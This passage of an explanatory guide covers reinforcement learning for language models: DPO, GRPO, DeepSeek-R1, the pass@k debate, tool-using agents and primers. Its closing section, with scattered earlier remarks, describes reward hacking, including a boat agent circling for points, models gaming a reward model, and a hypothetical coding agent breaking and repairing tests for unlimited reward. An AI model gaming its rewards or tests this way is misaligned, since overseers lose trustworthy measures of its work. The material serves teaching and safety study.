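Z(x) is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and a pair of responses, where w is the one the person preferred and l is the other:

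loss = −log σ(β log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)))

As before, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). In the example with two responses, the best policy at β = 0.5 raises the probability of the second response from 0.1 to 0.451 and lowers that of the first from 0.9 to 0.549. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.51 for the second response and −0.49 for the first. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by β recovers the original reward gap of 1 from the probabilities alone.

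The program can therefore train on stored comparisons, much as in supervised learning, without sampling responses, training a separate reward model or estimating advantages. Each update makes w more likely relative to l. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for less. If its implied rewards differ by 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.12 when the order is right and 0.88 when it is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could start producing degenerate text without this weighting.

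In the DPO paper's own tests on the Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. In Ahmadian and colleagues' figures for the same task, PPO is one point ahead of DPO, so neither method has a clear advantage on this task.

DPO's main theoretical weakness is that its data are off-policy. The stored responses come from an earlier, often different, model, so the policy gets no feedback on its current mistakes. The Pong agent's endless rallies show the risk of learning from old comparisons. Early evidence for DPO was more reassuring. When Rafailov and colleagues tested the models on news articles instead of Reddit posts, DPO still beat PPO, with a win rate of 36% to PPO's 26%.

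### Reproducing RLHF with PPO

After their post on OpenAI's first RLHF code, Huang and colleagues reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' later work at OpenAI on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, using four seeds for each size and the same learning rate at every stage. Larger models did better, as OpenAI had found, and GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-weight model's summaries above the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

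Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run had a win rate of only 67.6% on the same task with a Pythia model of the same size. The judges differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower figure adds to the suspicion that PPO could have done better in that comparison.

Huang and colleagues list 25 details. Several have no counterpart in a game:

| Detail | Reason |
|---|---|
| Read the reward only at the token that ends the text | The reward model's outputs at other tokens are meaningless, and almost always negative |
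| Give a response without an end token a fixed score of −1 | It has no valid score, and the penalty discourages rambling |
| Use a separate token to pad short texts | If the end token doubles as padding, fine-tuning skips it and the model doesn't learn to stop |
| Turn off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training | Otherwise PPO's ratios don't start at 1 and the KL estimates are unreliable |
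| Start the critic from the reward model | It improves the first updates and reduces drift |

The fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses makes sense only if finished responses usually score higher. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which responses the reward model predicts people will prefer, but it can change what the policy learns. If typical summaries scored −5, for example, the policy would get a higher score by never finishing. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

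On held-out comparisons, the reward models agreed with the human choice 63% of the time at the smallest size and 69% at the largest. When Huang and colleagues trained DPO on the same data in the same order, its implied rewards predicted human choices less accurately than the separate reward models did, at all three sizes and with every seed. The implied rewards of the preferred responses also generally fell during training, which means that DPO made even these responses less likely, though it reduced the likelihood of the rejected ones even more.

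Length also complicates these results, because PPO's summaries were generally longer than the fine-tuned model's and longer summaries won more often. Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, and PPO still won at every length. An optional step that rescales the rewards mostly made the summaries shorter. It seemed to lower the win rate, but the difference disappeared at equal length.

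Two of the smallest models earned a higher total reward than the others but beat the human summaries less than 20% of the time. They had learned to run words together without spaces. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85, so at β = 0.05 the KL penalty lowered their total reward by only 2.5 and 4.25 points. A learner who watched only the total reward would have thought these were the best runs, so it helps to plot the KL divergence separately and read some of the responses.

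### What RLHF needs from the textbook

| Concept | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, rollout | Needed | The model is the policy, and each response is a rollout |
| Policy gradient | Needed | PPO and RLOO both use it; DPO replaces it with a supervised loss |
| Baseline, advantage | Needed | RLOO is little more than a policy gradient with a good baseline |
| Bandit | Needed | RLOO treats a response as one action |
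| On-policy and off-policy | Needed | The distinction separates PPO and RLOO from DPO |
| Imitation learning | Needed | It produces the starting policy and the reference model |
| Reward | Changed | It is an estimate of human preferences, and its zero point is arbitrary |
| Optimal policy | Changed | It keeps some randomness and depends on the reference model |
| Markov decision process | Changed | The next state is certain |
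| Exploration | Changed | Random sampling of tokens supplies it, and the KL penalty limits it |
| Critic, TD errors, GAE | Changed | PPO uses them; RLOO and DPO don't |
| Importance ratio, clip | Changed | They rarely matter when the policy changes slowly |
| Discounting | Idle | Gamma is 1 |
| Q-learning, replay buffer, target network | Idle | None of these methods learns a table or network of action values |
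| Dynamic programming | Idle | There are far too many possible texts to go through |

These conclusions apply to a model that writes a single response. Lambert expects that discounting may become useful again for models that use tools over several steps.

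## Reinforcement learning on reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers train these models largely on verifiable rewards, which need no reward model. Training is simpler than RLHF with PPO when the model writes a single response, but several problems described in the older primers apply again when it calls tools over many steps.

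### One training step

GRPO has become the standard algorithm for this training, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to each problem in a batch.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Some set-ups add a small reward for following the required format.
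3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Every token in the response gets that advantage, and PPO's clipped objective updates the weights.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 problems, with eight responses to each problem and up to 8,192 tokens per response.

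Suppose a group of four responses receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Method | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 1 | −0.33 |

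As in the RLHF example, the last two rows differ only by a constant factor, here 4/3. A learner who checks these figures in PyTorch may get 1.5 and −0.5 for GRPO, because PyTorch's standard deviation by default divides by one less than the number of responses.

If all four responses are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The advantages are also 0 if all four are correct. Cai, Fang and colleagues call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), and the model learns nothing from their rewards. Very easy problems therefore waste as much computing as very hard ones. With eight responses, only 7.7% of groups contain both correct and wrong answers if the model solves the problem 1% or 99% of the time. In PPO, a group of failures can still lower the probability of what the model wrote, because the critic may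 have predicted some reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. In a group of eight responses with one correct, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 66% of the total for a group with four correct, compared with 44% without the division. Lambert describes this as a trade-off. The division gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, which can distort training, but the model may learn the most from a hard problem with a single correct response.

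### Length bias and the probability ratio

Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. A wrong response of 2,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 200 tokens gets. Long correct responses likewise get less reinforcement per token than short ones. This favors short correct responses and long wrong ones, so an increase in response length during training doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to think more carefully.

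A variant called DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length. Both give tokens in long and short responses the same weight, so longer responses have more influence overall.

Two later variants, GSPO and CISPO, treat the ratio between a token's new and old probability differently. Suppose a correct response has four tokens with ratios of 1.3, 1, 0.9 and 1, and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2.

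- GRPO gives the first token no further gradient. If that token starts a rare but important step in the reasoning, the model stops learning to write it for the rest of the batch.
- GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the four, which is 1.04. This is inside the range, so all four tokens keep their gradient. If the mean were outside the range, the whole response could drop out.
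- CISPO caps the first token's weight at 1.2 but keeps its gradient. This biases the update slightly and prevents any one token from dominating it.

Both variants come from organisations that train very large models in which each token uses only part of the weights. Token ratios are unstable in such models. Lambert thinks the variants matter less in small academic experiments. A beginner can start with GRPO and learn the others when a paper uses them.

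### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, the best-known model trained this way, in January 2025. *Nature* published the study that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The model has 671 billion weights, with about 37 billion of them active for any one token, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a study of its medical knowledge.

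DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it on worked examples. The rewards covered only correct answers and the required format, so they didn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), as quoted by Wolfe, says DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because it found that the policy might exploit one in large-scale training. R1-Zero reasoned well, but the paper reports that its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

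The full R1 went through four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, sets out:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. GRPO on reasoning tasks, with rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, which combined the model's own best responses with data on other tasks.
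4. A second round of RL on all kinds of tasks, which added reward models for human preferences.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME competition and 97.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt per problem, according to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*. These scores result from the whole training sequence, so they don't show how much RL contributed. R1-Zero is better evidence of RL's contribution. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to reflect on its own work without examples of how to do so, and many readers took this to mean that RL had taught the model a new way to think.

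### New abilities or likelier ones

Yue and colleagues tested that interpretation with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If RL only made an existing ability more likely to appear, the base model (the model before RL) should therefore also show that ability when given enough attempts.

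The RL models did better on mathematics, code and visual problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than the RL model with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised scores for every number of attempts.

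Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the responses to 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them found at least one response with correct reasoning. The base model's correct answers to hard competition problems were often long and reflective too, which makes R1-Zero's reflection less surprising. Their claim that every reasoning path of the RL model already exists in the base model has weaker support, because it rests partly on comparing the probabilities of responses to just two problems.

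Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine public models trained by RL, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one narrowly met his statistical standard for a crossover, an early lead followed by a later loss, and none did after he corrected for the number of tests. The results also depended on the limit on response length. One base model and its RL version showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens but a clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its responses and the RL version in 12.2%.

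The effect is still real in some models. On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. There was no clear evidence that two models with 7 billion weights fell behind theirs. Yang also trained four versions of a small model with GRPO, and all four fell behind near 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

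His explanation is that RL made most hard problems easier but left the model stuck on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, rather than causing a general narrowing. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the problems where it was stuck, it usually gave the same wrong answer every time, and giving it up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to start from mostly didn't help. Adding such a problem to the training set might not help either, since identical wrong answers all get the same reward, which leaves no advantages to learn from.

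The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where researchers control what the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on puzzles in which rules shorten strings of letters. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "a" in two steps. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and limiting responses to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder puzzles one rule at a time.

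On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. The GRPO model reliably solved such puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, such as "bae" to "a", although its pretraining data contained only single rules. Puzzles from the two hardest levels weren't in the RL training either, so it had learned the merged steps on easier ones. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful responses worked less well, because it trains the model to copy every step of those responses, including invalid ones. GRPO also compares successes with failures and so discourages steps more common in failures. The researchers found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

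Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new abilities by making the individual steps of a solution more reliable. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. Anyone who tests the whole task will see a new ability, even though training only made each step more likely to be correct.

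RL still needs some successes to start from. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models that could reliably carry out every step sometimes failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for RL to succeed. Qu therefore expects results to depend on whether the base model can already solve the task occasionally, can only carry out the individual steps, or can't carry out some of those steps.

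The choice of training problems matters for the same reason. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Hard problems did more to widen the range of problems the model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. Cai and colleagues combined RL with a few solutions from a stronger model to problems at the edge of the trained model's ability. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The result is weak evidence about RL alone, because the gains may have come from the stronger model's solutions.

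The evidence favours Yue and colleagues for ordinary RL on mathematics that the base model already knows fairly well, but it doesn't support a general limit, and the losses are smaller and less general than they first appeared. For safety work, sampling a base model many times can reveal abilities that RL might make routine. If sampling doesn't reveal an ability, the model might still be able to assemble it from steps it already has. Testing those steps separately would catch some of these cases.

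### Agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues suggest that RL may add little partly because the model never interacts with anything. Agents that run code or browse the web do interact, and they receive text they didn't write.

The policy-gradient derivation in Spinning Up shows how to handle text the model didn't write, such as a web page or an error message. The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient, so the loss should include only the tokens the model wrote. Including other tokens would also train the model to predict tool output.

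If long horizons lead programmers to use a discount factor again, they have to decide what counts as a step, such as a tool call or a token. An agent that makes 50 tool calls of 200 tokens each writes 10,000 tokens. The first call still gets 61% of the final reward if gamma is 0.99 per call, but practically none if gamma is 0.99 per token.

The agent also sees only part of its environment. A coding agent sees only the files it has opened, and a failed test may look the same whether the code is wrong or a server is down. Programs that play Atari combine several frames to recover information missing from a single one. A language model can use its transcript for this, but a long task can produce more text than the model can take in. The software running the agent then cuts some of the text, and may remove information the agent needs to choose well.

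Exploration becomes harder as tasks get longer. If a task has 30 parts and the agent completes each with 80% probability, it finishes the whole task about once in 800 attempts, and only about 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Developers can reward intermediate steps, as designers of robot tasks do, with the same risk of rewarding the wrong thing. They can also start with shorter tasks, which is how the letter-puzzle model reached levels it had never trained on.

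Credit assignment gets worse for a similar reason. If an agent makes 49 sensible calls and one that deletes a needed file, GRPO gives all 50 the same negative advantage. The group average is also a poor baseline late in a run, because by then each run has reached a different situation. A critic could estimate the value of each situation, so the case against critics in single-response RLHF may not apply here. Another option is to restart several runs from the same midpoint, but this requires copying the environment, which is feasible for a folder of code but usually impossible for a live website.

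Stale data are a problem even without tools. Lambert notes that reasoning models can need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer, and one slow response or tool call can leave most of the hardware idle. Many systems therefore generate responses on one set of machines and update the weights on another, without waiting for every response to finish, so some of the data come from a slightly older policy.

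Truncated importance sampling limits the damage by capping the usual off-policy ratio. If a token has a probability of 0.03 under the current model and 0.01 under the older model that generated it, the ratio is 3, and a cap of 2 reduces it to 2. Ratios below the cap don't change. As with CISPO, the cap adds a little bias.

### What a learner trained on games would predict

Someone who has trained agents on games would correctly predict that the policy has no successful attempts to learn from on a task it never solves, that data from earlier versions of the policy need a correction, and that one reward at the end of a long run gives little information about any single action. They would also correctly expect the policy to learn whatever the checker rewards, including ways to pass a test without solving the problem.

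Newcomers' largest mistake would probably be to credit RL with everything the trained model can do. Unlike an Atari agent, a language model has much of its skill before RL begins, as the gains from training with random rewards suggest. A rising average score could also mislead newcomers, since the model may solve its usual problems more often but stop solving a few that it used to solve occasionally.

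Some standard remedies from reinforcement learning for games also helped less than expected in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's didn't recover the lost solutions. A small KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to its starting point, but it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered. The gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was 42.6 points with leave-one-out REINFORCE and 43.9 with GRPO, and the other algorithms tested fell in between. A learner who wants a model to solve new problems may therefore get further by changing the training problems or the starting model than by changing the algorithm.

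## Primers written for language models

A newcomer can now learn how RL changes a language model without first training an agent to play a game. The fullest primer is Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). It is current on language models but less reliable on older RL, and its exercises need far more hardware than CartPole.

### The RLHF Book

Lambert bought the book's web address in May 2024 and drafted the first chapters that August, according to his changelog. In *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he says he wanted to document methods that he couldn't find explained online. One was rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses and learns from the best-scoring ones. He finished a first version in April 2025, expanded the material on reasoning models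 in June and added tool use in July.

In January 2026 Lambert reorganised the chapters to match the print edition. Manning's author page, *Nathan Lambert*, lists that edition at 312 pages and dates it July 2026. The web version is still free and comes with 12 hours of lectures, a small codebase and a collection of responses for comparing models at different stages of training. Lambert concedes that the title is a little outdated, since the book covers most of what developers do to a language model after pretraining. Only about a quarter of the book is about RL.

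The 17 chapters roughly follow the order in which engineers train a model:

| Chapters | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Introduction, history and an overview of training |
| 4–5 | Fine-tuning on instructions; reward models |
| 6–7 | RL; reasoning models |
| 8–9 | DPO and its relatives; rejection sampling |
| 10–12 | Human preferences, preference data and synthetic data |
| 13 | Tool use |
| 14–15 | Over-optimization, which includes reward hacking; ways to limit it |
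| 16–17 | Evaluation; a model's character and product behaviour |

Readers therefore learn where the reward comes from before they learn how to maximise it, whereas in Spinning Up the environment supplies the reward. But a reader who stops after chapter 7, where the algorithms end, misses chapter 14, which covers what goes wrong when a policy is optimised too hard against an imperfect reward. People entering AI safety could read it straight after chapter 6.

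Lambert's RL chapter opens its mathematics with the policy gradient:

Δθ ∝ Ψ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

The gradient gives the direction that makes a token more likely, and Ψ measures how good the outcome was. Most of the algorithms that follow differ in how they calculate Ψ and how far they let the policy move. Sutton and Barto take 320 pages to reach this point. Lambert defines the return with a discount factor, then sets gamma to 1 for RLHF because the reward applies to the whole response. Part of one paragraph covers the Bellman equation, first in its general form and then in the simpler form for language models. This order works well for someone who wants to read GRPO code soon, but it gives much less practice with value functions, which appear mainly as a component of PPO.

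The online chapter is newer than the printed one, which Lambert prepared in April 2026. It explains *score centering*, a correction that Marek and Ryabinin published that September. By Achiam's lemma, the gradient of log π averages zero over the model's own tokens. If a slightly different program samples those tokens, the average is no longer zero, and the weights can drift in a direction unrelated to which tokens did well. Score centering subtracts that average. Lambert writes that many leading labs quietly report using it, but outsiders can't easily check this. Readers who know the lemma from Spinning Up will recognise most of the derivation.

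Lambert describes his book as "not a beginner book" and aims it at people who have finished a computer science degree. Sutton and Barto state lower prerequisites for theirs.

### Reversing words and finding silent bugs

The first suggested RL experiment trains Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to spell words backwards. The task is a good choice because a reader can see at a glance whether the model has swapped two letters or ignored the question. Learners run GRPO and plot correct answers separately from correct formatting. They also check whether each group of sampled responses contains both good and bad ones.

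They then repeat the run with REINFORCE and RLOO to see how the baseline affects the noise. In another experiment, they vary the number of responses per word and the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. A very low temperature can make all the responses the same, and a very high one can produce too many malformed answers. Lambert has no equivalent RL exercise ready for school mathematics, so he sends readers to the reward-model and rejection-sampling code and invites someone to contribute a configuration.

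Lambert's *Lecture 4* covers the debugging that the older primers teach on games. He thinks the hardest bugs are silent mistakes in the code, as Achiam does, but many of the mistakes are different:

- **The loss includes the prompt.** The program then spends part of the update on text the model didn't write.
- **The reward is in the wrong place.** Programs pad short responses to match the longest one. If the code puts the reward in the last column instead of at the last real token, a short response may never receive it.
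- **The "current" probabilities are old ones.** The ratio then stays near 1 even after the first minibatch, and the clip never activates.
- **Every response in a group has the same reward.** GRPO's standard deviation is 0, and dividing by it gives an undefined number. Lambert's code adds 0.0001 to the divisor, which makes the advantages 0.

Lambert also recommends larger batches as one of the simplest ways to stabilize training, and lists 256 to 1,024 prompts as a typical range. That advice is hard to follow on a single GPU.

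### What AlphaGo used

Lambert's online RL chapter still wrongly says that AlphaGo used deep Q-networks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves, which is behaviour cloning. DeepMind then improved this policy by having it play against earlier versions of itself and updating it with a policy gradient. A second network learned to predict the winner from positions in these self-play games, and a tree search combined the two networks to choose each move. The confusion may come from the value called Q that the search stored for each move, which was an average over simulated continuations and not the output of a Q-network.

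Lambert contrasts AlphaGo with policy-gradient methods, but AlphaGo's training included one. The mistake is in an aside and doesn't affect any of the formulas. Sutton and Barto's case study of Go describes the system correctly, so their book is a good check on Lambert's remarks about older RL.

### Guides, books and courses

Kevin Murphy, who also wrote widely used machine-learning textbooks, posted *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* in December 2024 and has revised it since. It covers more of RL than any other recent primer here, including value-based methods, policy gradients, model-based RL and language models. It is dense and mathematical, so it works better as a reference for readers who have seen the ideas before than as a first course.

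Wolfe's long online guide to RL for language models starts from first principles, explains both the token-by-token view and the bandit view, and works up to recent research. It is easier to start with than Murphy's overview. Most sections end with a link to a longer post, so readers can stop at the level they need. Wolfe names the RLHF Book, Sutton and Barto, and Spinning Up among his sources, and quotes Spinning Up to explain the advantage. Some learners now read the new guides instead of the old ones, but the new guides still depend on the old ones for definitions.

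Wolfe writes that verifiable rewards carry a much lower risk of reward hacking because they come from a fixed rule rather than a reward model. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert likewise describes such a reward as ground truth that leaves the policy less to exploit. This is plausible for a mathematics problem with one known answer, but less convincing for code, because software tests can accept a wrong program and will do so every time it is submitted.

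Sebastian Raschka's *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)* (2026), also from Manning, is 440 pages long and came out in print in July 2026. Readers code the methods step by step, starting from a small pretrained model, and spend two chapters on GRPO. They also try to improve the model's answers without training it, which helps show what RL added. The book suits people who learn by programming, but it covers a much narrower part of RL than Murphy or Lambert.

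Hugging Face's LLM Course includes a chapter on reasoning models, with an exercise that uses GRPO in TRL to train a model with 135 million parameters. The reward depends only on response length, so a model could earn full marks with nonsense of the right length. Learners who read the outputs can see early on that a reward may leave out qualities they care about. Hugging Face's separate smol course covers fine-tuning and learning from preferences.

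Stanford's CS224R includes lectures on older RL methods and a default project on RL for language models. Stanford also offers CS336, which posts its assignments publicly. In the fifth assignment from spring 2025, students implement supervised fine-tuning and GRPO and apply them to a 1.5-billion-parameter math model. An optional supplement covers safety and learning from preferences. Outsiders can use the instructions and tests but need their own GPUs.

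SafeRLHub, which its developers posted on LessWrong in 2025, is the only one of these resources built around RL failures. It began as a hackathon demo, and the developers wanted it to be a more interactive, updated Spinning Up with a focus on alignment. Users adjust the discount factor and exploration rate of an agent that plays blackjack, then work through examples of reward hacking and of *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The developers cite the risks of RL on reasoning models as the reason for the project, but users practise on a blackjack agent that stores its action values in a table. The 2025 version was an early demo that still needed feedback, so it is better as an introduction to these failures than as training in how to study them.

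### Which primer covers what

In the table, "much" means that a primer teaches the topic at length, "some" means that it introduces the topic, and a dash means that it covers little or none of it. The table also includes Sutton and Barto and Spinning Up for comparison.

| Primer | Bellman equations | Exploration | Off-policy learning | Policy gradients | Reward models | GRPO | Tool-using agents | Reward hacking |
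|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | Much | Much | Much | Much | – | – | – | Some |
| Spinning Up | Some | Some | Much | Much | – | – | – | – |
| RLHF Book | Some | – | Some | Much | Much | Much | Some | Much |
| Murphy | Much | Much | Much | Much | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Wolfe | Some | – | Some | Much | Some | Much | Some | Some |
| Raschka | – | – | – | Some | – | Much | – | – |
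| Hugging Face LLM Course | – | – | – | Some | – | Much | – | – |
| CS224R | Much | Some | Much | Much | Much | Some | Varies by year | – |
| SafeRLHub | Some | Some | – | – | – | – | – | Much |

Of the topics in the table, the primers cover tool-using agents worst. Even Lambert's chapter on them spends much of its space on how a model calls a tool and reads the result. This is unfortunate because exploration, critics and discounting are most likely to matter again in long tasks with tools, and several of the newer primers cover those topics least.

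### From CartPole to a 24-gigabyte card

CartPole's observation is four numbers, and a typical policy and critic together have about 9,000 weights, which take up 37 kilobytes at four bytes each. Any recent laptop can train the agent in minutes without a graphics processor.

Qwen3-1.7B has nearly 200,000 times as many weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 3.4 gigabytes. Training also needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight, so the total is 13.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or 27.2 at four. The program also needs memory for the text it is processing. According to the original README for what is now the RLHF Book's code, GRPO can train this model on a single A10G, a data-centre graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The developers used plain PyTorch so that learners can step through the program with a debugger, much as they can with CleanRL.

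A good gaming laptop may not have enough memory to train a language model with GRPO. *GRPO VRAM Requirements For the GPU Poor*, a post on the blog of the software company Oxen, describes running TRL's sample GRPO code on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and getting an out-of-memory error. Learners can reduce memory use by choosing a smaller model, shortening the responses or training only a small set of added weights. PPO needs more memory than GRPO because it also uses a critic.

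### What a learner misses by starting here

The biggest drawback of learning on a language model is that experiments are harder to repeat. With CartPole, someone can break the advantage calculation on purpose, run ten seeds, fix it and run ten more in an afternoon. With a language model, the same 20 runs could take days or cost a noticeable amount of money, so a beginner is likely to do one run and trust it. The pretrained model can also hide mistakes, as the gains from random rewards showed.

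Learners also get little practice with environments that respond to an agent's actions. When the task is reversing a word, nothing the model writes changes the next problem. A learner who has programmed the cliff example can more easily follow the older safety papers on interruption and shutdown. Lambert's RL chapter doesn't prepare readers for those papers.

These gaps don't justify spending several months on games before studying RLHF or reasoning models. A reader could fill in much of what is missing in a few days by writing the policy gradient for CartPole, running it with several seeds, and programming the cliff example before renting a GPU.

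## Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in ways the designer did not intend. The games in the older primers teach readers to work out which behaviour a reward favours, a skill that also applies well to language models. They prepare readers less well for a policy that can describe what the designer wanted but exploits the task anyway.

### The boat race

The best-known example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

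A simplified version shows why. Suppose that crossing the finish line pays 10 and ends the game, while circling pays 1 every five steps forever. The return from circling is

γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ⁵)

With gamma at 0.99, this comes to 19.4, so even an agent about to cross the line does better by turning around. With gamma at 0.95, it comes to 3.4, and the agent should finish. The better choice changes at a gamma of about 0.981.

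Lowering gamma doesn't reliably stop the circling, because it also shrinks the discounted reward for finishing. If the finish is 60 steps away and gamma is 0.95, the 10 points are worth only 0.46 now, and the agent prefers circling again. At that gamma, the agent prefers finishing only if the finish is within 20 steps.

The learning algorithm worked correctly in the lagoon, and a better one would probably have found the loop sooner. Someone who watched only the average return would have called the run a success.

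### Extra rewards that can't pay for loops

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not a particular way of achieving it. A chess program should get its reward for winning. If it also gets points for taking pieces, it may learn to take them even if that means losing the game. Even so, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

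Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a *potential* Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a boat passes three points, A, B and C, with potentials of 2, 5 and 8, and gamma is 0.9.

| Move | Extra reward | Value at the start |
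|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 1.98 |
| C back to A | 0.9 × 2 − 8 = −6.2 | −5.02 |

The boat gains extra reward on the way out but loses more on the way back, so one lap totals −0.54. Circling forever totals −2. If the boat goes from C to the finish, which has a potential of 0, the extra reward for the last move is −8 and the total is again −2. Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave only the starting point's −Φ(A). The extra rewards therefore add the same amount to both plans, and which plan is better depends only on the original reward.

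Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that several algorithms make the same updates without the added reward if they start with the potentials as their value estimates. Sutton and Barto similarly recommend leaving the reward alone and giving the value function a good initial guess.

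DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. That is correct if the underlying reward was for finishing the race. But OpenAI trained the agent on the game's score, and adding potential-based shaping to that score would have left circling just as attractive, because such shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even when that policy isn't what the designers wanted.

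The same calculation applies to language-model agents. A designer might give a coding agent 1 point each time a failing test starts to pass. The agent could then earn unlimited points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code. If the potential is the number of passing tests and gamma is 1, the agent loses a point when it breaks the code and regains it when it repairs the code.

### How experts design rewards

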